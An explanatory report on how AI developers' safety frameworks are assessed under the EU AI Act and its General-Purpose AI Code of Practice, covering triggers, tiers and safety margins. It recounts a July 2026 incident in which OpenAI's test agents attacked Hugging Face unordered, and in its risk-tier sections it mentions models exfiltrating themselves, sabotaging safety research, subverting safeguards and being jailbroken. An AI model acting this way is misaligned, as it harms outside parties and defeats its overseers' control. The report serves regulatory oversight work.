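# Adequacy assessments of AI developers' safety frameworks under the EU AI Act

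## What are safety and security frameworks, and what does EU law require of them?

A safety and security framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and reduce the large-scale risks of its most capable models. These frameworks have had a legal role in the European Union since 2025. Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary set of commitments under the EU's AI Act, promise to write a framework, follow it, and periodically review whether it is still adequate. They give the framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Office has been able to enforce the provisions of the Act that underlie the Code since 2 August 2026.

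### Where the frameworks came from

Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Under both, the developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model has such a capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before it continues developing or releasing it. Anthropic modelled its numbered safety levels on those laboratories use for handling pathogens. OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, and committed not to release a model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place.

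At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Nobody could enforce these commitments. Each company picked its own thresholds, judged its own compliance and could rewrite its framework at any time.

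The Code's drafters kept the conditional rule and added minimum content. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, summarises that content. A framework must define systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of risk based mainly on what a model can do, and set safeguards for each tier. It must also state when the developer will run evaluations, when it expects its models to exceed the highest tier reached so far, who in the company is responsible for each risk, and how outside advice, including from governments, affects decisions to build or release models. The developer must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

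### From a compute threshold to a framework

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model counts as a model with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, so the total is a rough measure of the computing used to train the model. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. A provider whose model meets the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission under Article 52(1). The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide are in this position.

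The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to those high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The effect can come from the model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition's breadth matters for frameworks because the voluntary policies of 2023 covered a much shorter list of catastrophes.

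Article 55 then places four duties on providers of such models, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 55*:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
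- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The four obligations include no duty to have a framework or to review one, so a provider could in principle meet them all without writing a document by that name. The requirement to have a framework comes from the Code, so it binds only the companies that chose to sign it.

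Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is published. Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The final version, dated 10 July 2025, followed three drafts. Of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter describe it as "a way of complying" with one subset of the Act's obligations, and providers can also comply in other ways.

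In July 2025 the European Commission told providers that signing the Code of Practice would bring a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. However, the Code's own statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the Code may be useful as best practice but "does not provide legal certainty". The two positions are compatible, since signing can offer more certainty than the alternatives without guaranteeing that a provider complies.

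The EU's legislators have since taken the more cautious view. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI". Recital 41, part of its explanatory preamble, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and states that they do not grant a presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards do grant one, so a company that follows a standard counts as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory of the Code falls short of Article 55 even if the signatory keeps every commitment.

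The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. A framework covers a developer's models as a group, so a signatory that has released even one qualifying model since August 2025 already needs one, even if its older models have until 2027 to comply.

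### Who has signed

The European Commission lists the code's signatories on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). On 9 September 2026 the list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, with a separate note that xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. Before the duties began to apply, Meta had announced that it would not sign, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

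The Commission does not break its list of 21 signatories down by chapter, and its *General FAQ* makes the safety chapter optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. At most 15 or so companies worldwide are above the threshold, so many of the smaller signatories (Fastweb, Open Hippo and Pleias, for instance) probably have no such model. Whether they signed the safety chapter is not public. The large developers presumably signed all three chapters, because the Commission singles out xAI as the exception.

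The list has also become shorter. Euronews counted 26 first signatories in August 2025. The European Commission still listed the company Accexible in April 2026 but no longer did by September, and its page gives no explanation. Providers can join at any time, so the number may well change again. The departures matter little for systemic risk as long as the frontier developers stay.

Meta made the Seoul promise and published a framework in February 2025 that looks much like those of the Code's signatories. But it has not committed under the Code to keep that framework adequate or to show it to the AI Office. Article 55 still applies to Meta in full if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

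### Four things that "adequacy" can mean

People in this area use "adequate" for at least four different judgements that are easy to confuse. Article 55 uses the word for a level of cybersecurity and a means of compliance, but never for a framework.

| Object of the judgement | Who judges | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signatory's own framework | The signatory | Measure 1.3 of the Code | A framework assessment, covering adequacy and adherence |
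| The Code as a text | The Commission, with the AI Board | Article 56(6) of the Act | A published assessment; favourable on 1 August 2025 |
| A non-signatory's other means of compliance | The Commission | Article 55(2) of the Act | No prescribed form |
| A developer's framework, seen by the regulator | The AI Office | General supervisory powers | No prescribed form |

The main assessment in the Code is the self-assessment by the signatory, the developer that signed it. At least once a year, the developer assesses whether its framework suits the risks of its models (adequacy) and whether it is following the framework (adherence).

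The Commission's judgement of the Code is the one most likely to cause confusion, because it is official, public and favourable. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, the Commission and the AI Board (which represents the member states) found the Code to be an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Under the wording then in force, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, they had to decide whether the Code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. They therefore compared the Code with the Act and did not assess any company's framework. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, records how the Commission matched the Code's twelve commitments to particular duties, with incident reporting set against Article 55(1)(c) and cybersecurity against Article 55(1)(d). A developer can truthfully advertise that it adheres to a code "assessed as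 adequate", but this gives no information about the quality of its own framework.

The Omnibus changed how this finding is made. Originally the AI Office and the Board made the assessment together, and the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act (a binding measure that fills in the detail of a law), which would have given it general validity across the EU. In the amended text, which the compliance firm Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 56*, the Commission makes the assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and can no longer approve a code. Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, but Recital 41 of the Omnibus gives the intended reading, that providers may rely on codes assessed as adequate. The recital cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2) for this, though the second reference looks like a slip for 55(2), because Article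 54 deals with authorised representatives. The Commission can still impose common rules in place of a code that the AI Office finds inadequate.

Providers that have not signed the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission" under Article 55(2), and the Commission assesses them directly against the Act's own duties. Meta would be in this position if it provided a model with systemic risk. A provider can also sign only part of the code. The European Commission notes that xAI signed only the safety chapter and must therefore use alternative means for transparency and copyright. A non-signatory would presumably offer its framework as evidence, but the law does not require it to have one. Article 55 also does not specify when the provider must submit its evidence, how long the Commission may take, or what form its answer should take.

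### Is there a formal procedure for the AI Office's own review?

The remaining judgement is the AI Office's own view of a developer's framework, which this report calls supervisory review. The Act does not appear to create a formal procedure for it.

The provisions closest to an adequacy assessment are in Article 56. The AI Office "shall aim to ensure" that participants in a code report regularly on the measures they have taken and the outcomes, and the Commission and the Board must monitor how far participants achieve the code's objectives. These duties concern how a code is working and do not lead to a decision on an individual framework. The enforcement provisions, Articles 88 to 94, give the Commission powers to monitor providers, demand documents, test models and order measures. The Commission could use any of these powers to examine a framework, but none of the provisions provides for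 a ruling on whether a framework is adequate.

The Commission's later rules on procedure do not fill the gap. Under Article 1 of the implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, the rules cover evaluations of models under Article 92 and proceedings that may end in a fine under Article 101. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation deals with technical access to models, the selection of independent experts, access to the file and limitation periods. A framework may well be used as evidence in either process, but the subject of an evaluation is the model, and the subject of a proceeding is the suspected infringement.

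AI systems are the products that companies build on top of models. For certain systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, the European Union used the Omnibus to add a detailed review procedure in new Articles 75a to 75d. The AI Office opens an investigation by decision, sends the company preliminary findings, can make the company's commitments binding, and must publish its decisions on non-compliance. It is also responsible for a conformity assessment of some high-risk systems before they reach the market. The legislators could have written a similar procedure for frameworks, with stages and an outcome, that same year, but they did not.

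The omission can be defended because frameworks change often, and a regulator that had to approve each version might end up endorsing documents that were out of date within months. But it leaves supervisory review with no timetable and no required result. The AI Office need not reach a view on a framework it receives, or tell anyone if it does. A developer therefore cannot obtain clearance for its framework, and its customers and critics cannot treat the AI Office's silence as approval.

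## What does the Code require when a developer assesses its own framework?

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the framework assessment in Measure 1.3, "Updating the Framework". A signatory promises to keep its framework current and "at least state-of-the-art", and the assessment is its main way of finding out whether the framework has to change. The rule, which is less than a page long, specifies when the assessment is due and what it must cover. The signatory chooses the method, the assessors and the length of the result.

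### When an assessment falls due

A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, counting from the day it placed the model on the market. It must assess it sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, "has been or will be materially undermined". Because the test includes "will be", a signatory that can foresee such a problem must not wait for it to occur.

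Measure 1.3 gives three examples of such grounds:

- the signatory is going to change how it develops models, and the change can reasonably be expected to make the systemic risks of at least one model unacceptable;
- a serious incident or a near miss has occurred, involving one of its own models or a similar one, and probably indicates that the risks of at least one of its models are unacceptable;
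- the risks of at least one model have changed materially or are likely to, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or because the model has gained new capabilities or propensities (tendencies in how it behaves).

The grounds concerning development methods and incidents apply only where risks look unacceptable, and a signatory decides what is acceptable using the criteria in its own framework. If those criteria are lax, few incidents will count as a sign of unacceptable risk, so flaws in a framework can delay its review. The ground concerning changed risks does not have this problem, because a material change is enough whether or not the resulting risk is still acceptable. The list is also open-ended, so a signatory could have reasonable grounds that match none of the examples.

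Measure 1.3 sets no deadline for starting or finishing an assessment triggered by an event. The signatory must update its framework "without undue delay" once it has done the assessment. For serious incidents, by contrast, Measure 9.3 gives the signatory between two and 15 days to send the AI Office a first report, depending on the harm.

### What the assessment has to answer

To assess adequacy, the signatory must judge whether the processes and measures in its framework are appropriate for the systemic risks of its models. It must consider how it develops, releases and uses the models now, and how it expects to over the next 12 months. In the Code, "use" includes the signatory's own use, so the assessment can also cover a model that the company runs only internally.

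In the notes to an earlier draft, the drafters explained that the assessment looks 12 months ahead because some safeguards, especially for security, can take up to a year to put in place. Suppose a developer forecasts that in eight months it will have a model in a higher systemic risk tier, and that the security it has promised for that tier will take 12 months to build. Even if its safeguards are suitable for its current models, the assessment would still have to report a four-month gap. The developer could close the gap by starting the security work earlier, delaying the model or changing the plan in some other way. Measure 1.1 already requires every framework to include the forecasts needed for this assessment.

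In the adherence part of the assessment, the signatory must record any instances since the last assessment in which it did not follow its framework, and the reasons for them. The Code sets no threshold of seriousness for these lapses, so the signatory must list even an evaluation that a team ran two weeks late, although such a delay would be unlikely to trigger an assessment. The signatory must also identify any measures it still needs to implement to keep following the framework. If the lapses or missing measures create a risk that it will depart from the framework again, it must include a plan to correct this.

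Whether a framework is adequate and whether the company follows it are separate questions, since a company can fully follow a weak framework or ignore an excellent one. Adherence is difficult to check from outside because most of the evidence is in the company's internal records.

If the signatory updates the framework, it must add a changelog describing how and why the text has changed, with a version number and the date. The update must then be "confirmed", which the Code's glossary defines as having received the approvals that the signatory's own governance procedures require.

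### What reaches the AI Office

Measure 1.4 requires a developer to give the AI Office its unredacted framework, and every update to it, within five business days of confirming them. The measure does not mention the assessment. A company that finishes an assessment in August and confirms the resulting changes in October therefore does not have to show the AI Office anything until five business days after that confirmation.

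The later reporting rules do not fill this gap, because they do not list the framework assessment among the contents of a Model Report. This report covers one model's risks and safeguards, and the AI Office receives it by the time the model goes on the market. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 list its contents, which include, among other items, the justification for accepting the model's risks, the results of evaluations and any available reports from outside evaluators. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and the updates must cover the same items.

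The Code is less clear about whether signatories must keep records of the assessment. Measure 10.1 lists four kinds of document that a signatory must hold ready for the AI Office, on the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, and sets a retention period of at least ten years after the model's release. The framework assessment is not one of the four. Signatories must also keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" that form part of their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can prove adherence to the Code on request. This very probably covers the assessment, because the glossary counts everything under Commitment 1, which includes Measure 1.3, as a "governance mitigation". But signatories may compile this information when the AI Office asks for it, and the ten-year period, which appears earlier in the measure,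 seems to apply only to the four documents.

Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

A signatory must be able to show, if asked, that it assessed its framework and what it decided, but it does not have to publish the assessment or send it to the AI Office. No rule expressly requires it to write the assessment up as a single document or to keep such a document for a fixed time.

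When an assessment leads a developer to change its framework, the AI Office will see evidence of it in the new framework's changelog. The AI Office receives no record of an assessment that finds no need for changes, unless it asks. A regulator would probably want to read the reasoning most closely in these cases, because the developer has reviewed its own rules and found nothing to improve.

### How the drafters arrived at this text

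The Code's second draft, which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024, proposed a more demanding procedure, with a commitment covering both adherence and adequacy assessments. Many stakeholders, especially providers, objected that this would create too much paperwork for too little gain in safety. They objected most to the adherence assessment, and wanted assessments after material changes rather than at fixed intervals.

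In March 2025 the chairs of the drafting groups responded with the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues. It still had a separate commitment on adequacy assessments, one of 16 for providers of models with systemic risk, but it no longer included the separate adherence assessment. Its detailed measures split the adequacy assessment into a general assessment of the framework, much like the one in the final Code, and an assessment for a single model still in development.

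A signatory would have had to send the AI Office this model-specific assessment within four weeks of notifying it that a model had met, or would meet, the Act's threshold. The assessment would have had to cover how the signatory intended to develop the model, the risks it had identified, its forecasts of the model's capabilities and risk tier, any results so far, its plans for further assessment and safeguards, and the risks that could arise before release. If those pre-release risks were significant and the facts had changed, the signatory would have had to update the assessment at development milestones, unless it had completed one in the previous 12 weeks.

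| | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Event that triggers an assessment | The signatory learns of material changes that could significantly undermine adequacy | Reasonable grounds to believe that adequacy or adherence has been or will be materially undermined |
| Start of the 12-month period | The signatory's first release of a model with systemic risk | "Their placing of the model on the market" |
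| Does the framework meet the Code? | An express question | No express question |
| Adherence | Is there strong reason to expect it over the next 12 months? | Past lapses, reasons, measures still needed, remediation plans |
| Evidence to consider | Best practice, research, incidents, existing independent expertise | No list |
| Who in the company receives the result | The supervisory body, within five business days | No general rule |
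| Assessment of one model during development | Goes to the AI Office within four weeks of notification | None |

The final text is stricter about adherence than the third draft. A company could have answered the draft's question about adherence with a confident prediction, but it now has to list its failures to follow its framework. The drafters removed detail on most other points. They also dropped the question of whether a framework adequately allows for uncertainty about future developments and about how well safeguards work.

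Under the third draft, each updated Model Report had to include an assessment of whether the signatory had followed its framework for that model since the previous report. The final Code moved this review of adherence from Model Reports into the framework assessment. Signatories must therefore examine their adherence more thoroughly than the third draft required, but they do not have to give the AI Office the document containing that review.

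*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued for deleting the model-specific assessment because a developer would usually still be training the model four weeks after notification. It argued that forecasts and plans from that stage would give a "premature, incomplete, and misleading picture", and that the Model Report would later provide better information. The final Code omits the measure, but many others commented on the draft, so this does not prove that the submission caused the change. The submission also proposed removing near misses from incident reporting, but the final Code still refers to them, both there and among the grounds for a framework assessment.

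The point about timing is fair, since a risk profile from the middle of training would often be wrong. But the drafters wanted to know whether the company could handle the model safely while building it, and a report delivered with the product comes too late for that. The final Code keeps the four-week period, but a signatory now has to confirm its framework within that time, and the framework describes the company's processes in general. Model Reports also include a high-level outline of development plans for the next six months, which restores some of the early warning for models that build on one already released.

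### A model released on 7 August 2025

Suppose a signatory placed its first model with systemic risk on the market on 7 August 2025, five days after the Act's duties for such models began to apply. Unless something triggered an earlier review, its first framework assessment was due by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. The signatory had to assess the framework's adequacy looking ahead to August 2027. It presumably had to assess its adherence since adopting the framework, because there was no earlier assessment to start from.

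The next due date is harder to determine. If the company had already done an assessment in March 2026 because of an incident, the phrase "whichever is sooner" could mean that the March assessment replaced the one due in August. But the 12-month intervals start when the model is placed on the market, which suggests that the anniversaries are fixed and the company had to do both assessments. It is also unclear what "the model" means for a company with several models. The third draft counted from the first release. The final wording could also mean that each model has its own anniversary, which would give a developer with four releases a year four due dates. A single date seems more sensible, since one assessment covers the whole framework.

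It is unclear whether any signatory has said that it carried out such an assessment. Signatories do not have to announce their assessments, so the lack of an announcement would not show that a company had missed its deadline. Framework updates are not reliable evidence either, because companies also update their frameworks for other reasons, and an assessment need not lead to an update.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

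In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has signed the Code, so the incident is a useful test of the Code's wording. The analysis below applies that wording to the incident and is not a finding that OpenAI or anyone else breached the Code, or that OpenAI failed to carry out an assessment.

The incident ground fits best. Measure 9.3 lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, among the serious incidents that signatories must report. A signatory must submit its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. Even an attack that did no serious harm could count as a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code applies even though the agents were being tested, because it covers a model's whole lifecycle,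 including development before release.

The last condition is that the incident must be likely to indicate that the risks of at least one model are unacceptable. OpenAI would judge this first, under its own criteria. It would be hard to argue that an attack on an outside company during a test provides no evidence about those risks, though a developer might say that the cause was a fault in the test set-up that it had since repaired. The ground concerning changed risks could also apply if the agents had shown new capabilities or propensities, or if the measures meant to contain them had proved less effective than before. An existing weakness that had only now been discovered would fit that ground less well.

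The adequacy part would then have to answer whether OpenAI's framework was suitable for risks that arise during testing, before any customer has access to a model. Several more specific questions follow from what the Code requires:

- Did the framework call for evaluations early enough, before agents received the tools and access that made an attack possible?
- Did its risk tiers for offensive cyber capabilities cover an attack that nobody had ordered?
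- Did its security measures treat the company's own models as a possible source of attacks? The Code's definition of "insider threats" expressly includes hostile operations by AI models.
- Would the same measures be enough for the more capable models that OpenAI expected to test over the following 12 months?

To assess adherence, OpenAI would have to establish whether its staff had followed the framework when setting up and supervising the test, list any departures and the reasons for them, and plan remedies if the same thing could happen again. If staff had followed every rule and the attack happened anyway, the rules were insufficient and OpenAI would need to change the framework. If they had broken a rule that would have prevented the attack, the framework's text might be sound, and OpenAI would need to improve supervision, staffing or training. An investigation could easily find both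 inadequate rules and failures to follow them.

The AI Office would learn a good deal about such an event without seeing the assessment. The final serious incident report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, must include an analysis of root causes, including any failure or circumvention of safeguards. If OpenAI changed its framework, the Office would also receive the changelog. It would not see OpenAI's reasoning about whether the framework as a whole was still adequate.

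Other companies may also have had a duty here, because the incident ground extends to "similar models". The glossary defines these as models that the signatory can assume, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances (the tools and access a model has). A signatory running comparable agents in comparable tests would have had to consider whether the attack on Hugging Face was also evidence about its own risks. If it was, a company whose annual assessment was due on 7 August might have had to do it a few weeks earlier.

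### Who decides what is "appropriate"?

Measure 1.3 uses the flexible word "appropriate" to describe both the framework's measures and the assessment itself. The glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best methods at the time, so the companies under review help to set the standard. The glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice. According to the first recital, appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

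The signatory makes the first judgement, but the AI Office can reach a different conclusion. One of the Code's stated objectives is to enable the Office to assess the compliance of providers that rely on the Code. Signatories also agree to interpret the safety chapter in light of its purpose and any guidance from the AI Office. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs recommended that the AI Office provide ongoing guidance on how to comply as circumstances change. Without such guidance, a company can only guess how much analysis an "appropriate" assessment needs.

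The Code's glossary does not define "reasonable grounds". On an ordinary reading, the test is what the evidence a company holds would lead a sensible person to believe. A developer with alarming test results therefore has grounds for an assessment even if its managers dismiss them. A developer could try to avoid having grounds by not looking for evidence, but other commitments limit this, since signatories must evaluate their models throughout the lifecycle, monitor them after release and search outside sources for incidents. The practical difficulty is that an outsider who wants to show that a company should have acted at a particular time has to know what the company knew then.

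The looseness also allows a very thin assessment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template that illustrates how this could happen, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. METR based it on the Code's third draft and offered it as an example, not as its ideal. The template's section on adequacy assessments restates the draft's questions almost word for word and adds nothing about who answers them, what evidence they use or what result would count as a failure. A developer that filled in the company-specific blanks and copied the rest would have promised to do assessments without deciding how. The template does include two safeguards that the final Code does not expressly require: the company would deliver each completed assessment to its management body or another independent body within five business days, and would keep it for at least 12 months after retiring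 the model.

### Should a developer assess itself?

There are good reasons to have developers assess their own frameworks. An adequacy assessment depends on plans for the coming year, including unannounced models, and no outsider knows these as well as the company does. The company can begin within hours of an incident, while an outside body would first need access, contracts and time to learn how the company works. A frank assessment also describes weaknesses in safeguards that attackers would want to know about, so each additional copy adds some risk, though the AI Office already receives unredacted frameworks and Model Reports that contain similar material.

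*Key Considerations* also argues that, because the science of evaluating AI is young and expert outside assessors are few, compulsory external assessment would use up scarce resources for uncertain benefit. That argument is about tests of models, however. Reviewing whether a company followed its own procedures is closer to ordinary auditing, so the shortage of specialists is a weaker objection to such reviews.

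The case against self-assessment is that the company has a stake in the result. If it finds its framework inadequate, it may have to add safeguards, delay a release or face awkward questions about models already on sale. The people who review the framework may also be the ones who wrote it. Even honest reviewers can be swayed, because "appropriate" leaves room for judgement and commercial pressure favours finding the framework adequate.

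Measure 8.1 of the Code, on responsibilities within the company, addresses part of this problem. A signatory must assign someone to assure its supervisory body, or another independent body, that its risk processes are adequate. In the measure's model arrangement, the executive who monitors risk may not also run research or product development, and an internal audit function supports the person who provides the assurance. External assurance is added "as appropriate". But the Code does not require any of these people to carry out, check or approve the framework assessment. The only link is an example for smaller companies, whose supervisory body may review risk management by approving the assessment. The Code requires outside evaluators of models to be independent of the company, which the glossary defines strictly, but Measure 1.3 has no such requirement.

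The seemingly obvious remedy of sending every assessment to the AI Office could make the assessments less candid. Signatories have to record their own lapses, and they have a reason to keep the list short and bland if they know the regulator will read it. The Code's preamble states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it offers no such reassurance for framework assessments. Keeping assessments private may therefore encourage candour, but the present arrangement does not fully provide that privacy, since the AI Office can ask for evidence at any time. A cautious lawyer would advise writing every assessment as if the regulator were going to read it, even though the AI Office would see only those it requested.

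## What must a framework contain to count as adequate?

Measure 1.1 of the Code lists what a framework must contain, and other parts of the Code, mainly Commitments 4, 6 and 8, add conditions for particular elements. The Code has no list of criteria for the company or the AI Office to use in judging adequacy. A framework can include every required element and still be inadequate, because the assessment under Measure 1.3 depends on whether the contents suit the developer's own models.

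The Code also gives little detail on how good each element has to be. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the drafters cut detail on frameworks from the final text and relied more on general principles. It suggests that the Commission may be hoping for a "market-led consensus". METR's template, revised in August 2025 to follow the final Code, gives some idea of what the missing detail could look like, but METR warns that the template may not fully comply and that its safeguards may be too weak for the risks they address.

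### Which risks the framework must cover

Every signatory must assess four "specified" systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

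The signatory must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's examples include risks to privacy and the environment, discrimination, and concentration of power. The signatory may use acceptance criteria other than tiers for these additional risks if tiers do not suit them, but must use tiers for the four specified risks.

Harmful manipulation is probably the hardest of the four risks to fit into this scheme. METR's template proposes tiers for the other three, but for manipulation it has only a placeholder and a note that the developer should define a measurable tier. A framework that left the placeholder empty would fail to meet an unusually clear requirement of the Code.

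### When to test

The framework must describe and justify its trigger points, the moments at which the developer runs extra, lighter evaluations of a model. The Code suggests tying them to time, training compute, stages of development, user access, the computing power a model uses when it answers, or the tools it can use. These lighter evaluations can be automated and need not meet the Code's full evaluation standards. Depending on the results, the developer must widen or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one.

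A promise to "evaluate models regularly and before major releases" would be a weak trigger, because nobody could show that the developer had missed an evaluation. A developer could instead commit to testing after every fourfold increase in training compute, every four weeks during later training, and before giving any internal agent unsupervised access to the internet. The developer would also have to explain why four weeks was short enough. Relying on training compute alone would be risky, since a model can become more dangerous without further training when it gets new tools or more computing time per task.

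A framework should make changes in user access a separate trigger for assessment. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, observes that evaluations have largely focused on standard external release. Trusted access programmes, which give selected users special access, have been considered less consistently. A model that is safe for the public behind strong filters may need a separate assessment before vetted biologists use it with fewer restrictions.

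### Tiers that somebody can measure

Besides capabilities, a systemic risk tier can take account of the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. Each specified risk must have at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer must therefore decide what it would do about a more dangerous model before it has one and is under pressure to release it.

METR's tier for cyber offence covers a model that could carry out damaging attacks on its own, at no greater cost than hiring human experts. METR's test for this is whether the model can solve, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Two evaluators with the same results would then probably agree on whether the model had reached the tier, which they could not do if the framework merely said that the model posed "significant cyber risk". The threshold still needs to be justified, because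 success at timed challenges is only indirect evidence of what a model could do to a hospital or a power grid.

The template's CBRN tier makes its threshold measurable in a different way, by comparing models with earlier ones. A model reaches the tier if it gives non-experts enough interactive help to make chemical or biological attacks with more than 100 deaths significantly more likely to succeed. Nobody can test this directly, so METR relies on the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, who each concluded, as a precaution, that their model might have reached an equivalent threshold. METR presumes that any model with scores similar to theirs on biological benchmarks has reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, indicates otherwise. The method is practical, but if those developers misjudged their models, everyone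 who uses it will repeat the error.

For loss of control, METR proposes one tier for automated AI research and another for sabotage. A model reaches the research tier if it succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. The sabotage tier lists outcomes such as a model copying itself out of the company or corrupting safety research, but has no comparable numerical threshold. METR acknowledges that its descriptions do not always explain how to measure a tier.

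The framework must also explain how the developer will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must justify why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. The overall risk is easy to neglect. For example, a model might fall just short of the limits for cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. A developer that assessed each risk separately would miss the combined danger of a model that could deceive people, break into systems and avoid oversight.

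Developers have so much choice that their results are hard to compare. GovAI found that methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk differ between companies. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) argues that developers also take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. The Code partly does this already by requiring signatories to justify their acceptance criteria in the framework and keep track of key decisions for the AI Office, but customers and outside researchers do not get that information.

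### The safety margin

When a developer applies its criteria, it must build in a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The sources of risk can change. A model may become more capable after the assessment, for example.
- The assessment can be wrong. Evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do (the Code calls this "under-elicitation"), or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate in the past.
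- Safeguards can fail. Someone may get around them or switch them off, and a model might subvert them.

The Code does not specify how large the safety margin must be. A framework that only promises to "take uncertainty into account" gives the developer no reason to change a decision it already wants to make. A stronger framework would explain how the margin changes the result.

Suppose a developer adopts METR's eight-hour cyber tier, and its tests show that a new model can handle five-hour challenges. The developer's tests of earlier models found only about two-thirds of the capability that outside experts later got from them, so it raises its estimate to 7.5 hours. It then raises the estimate to nine hours because it expects better tools to add another 20 per cent in the months after release. The developer should treat the model as having reached the tier, even though no test has shown this.

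The developer would make a similar allowance for safeguards. If a filter blocked 95 per cent of harmful requests in tests, the developer might plan for a lower rate once attackers had studied the filter. These figures are invented, but in a real framework a developer could state its own and explain where they came from. In the Model Report, the developer would have to give details of the margin it actually used.

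### Safeguards and forecasts for each tier

For each tier, the framework must outline the safety and security measures the developer would need once a model reached that tier. The safety measures must withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) or further training that removes its refusals.

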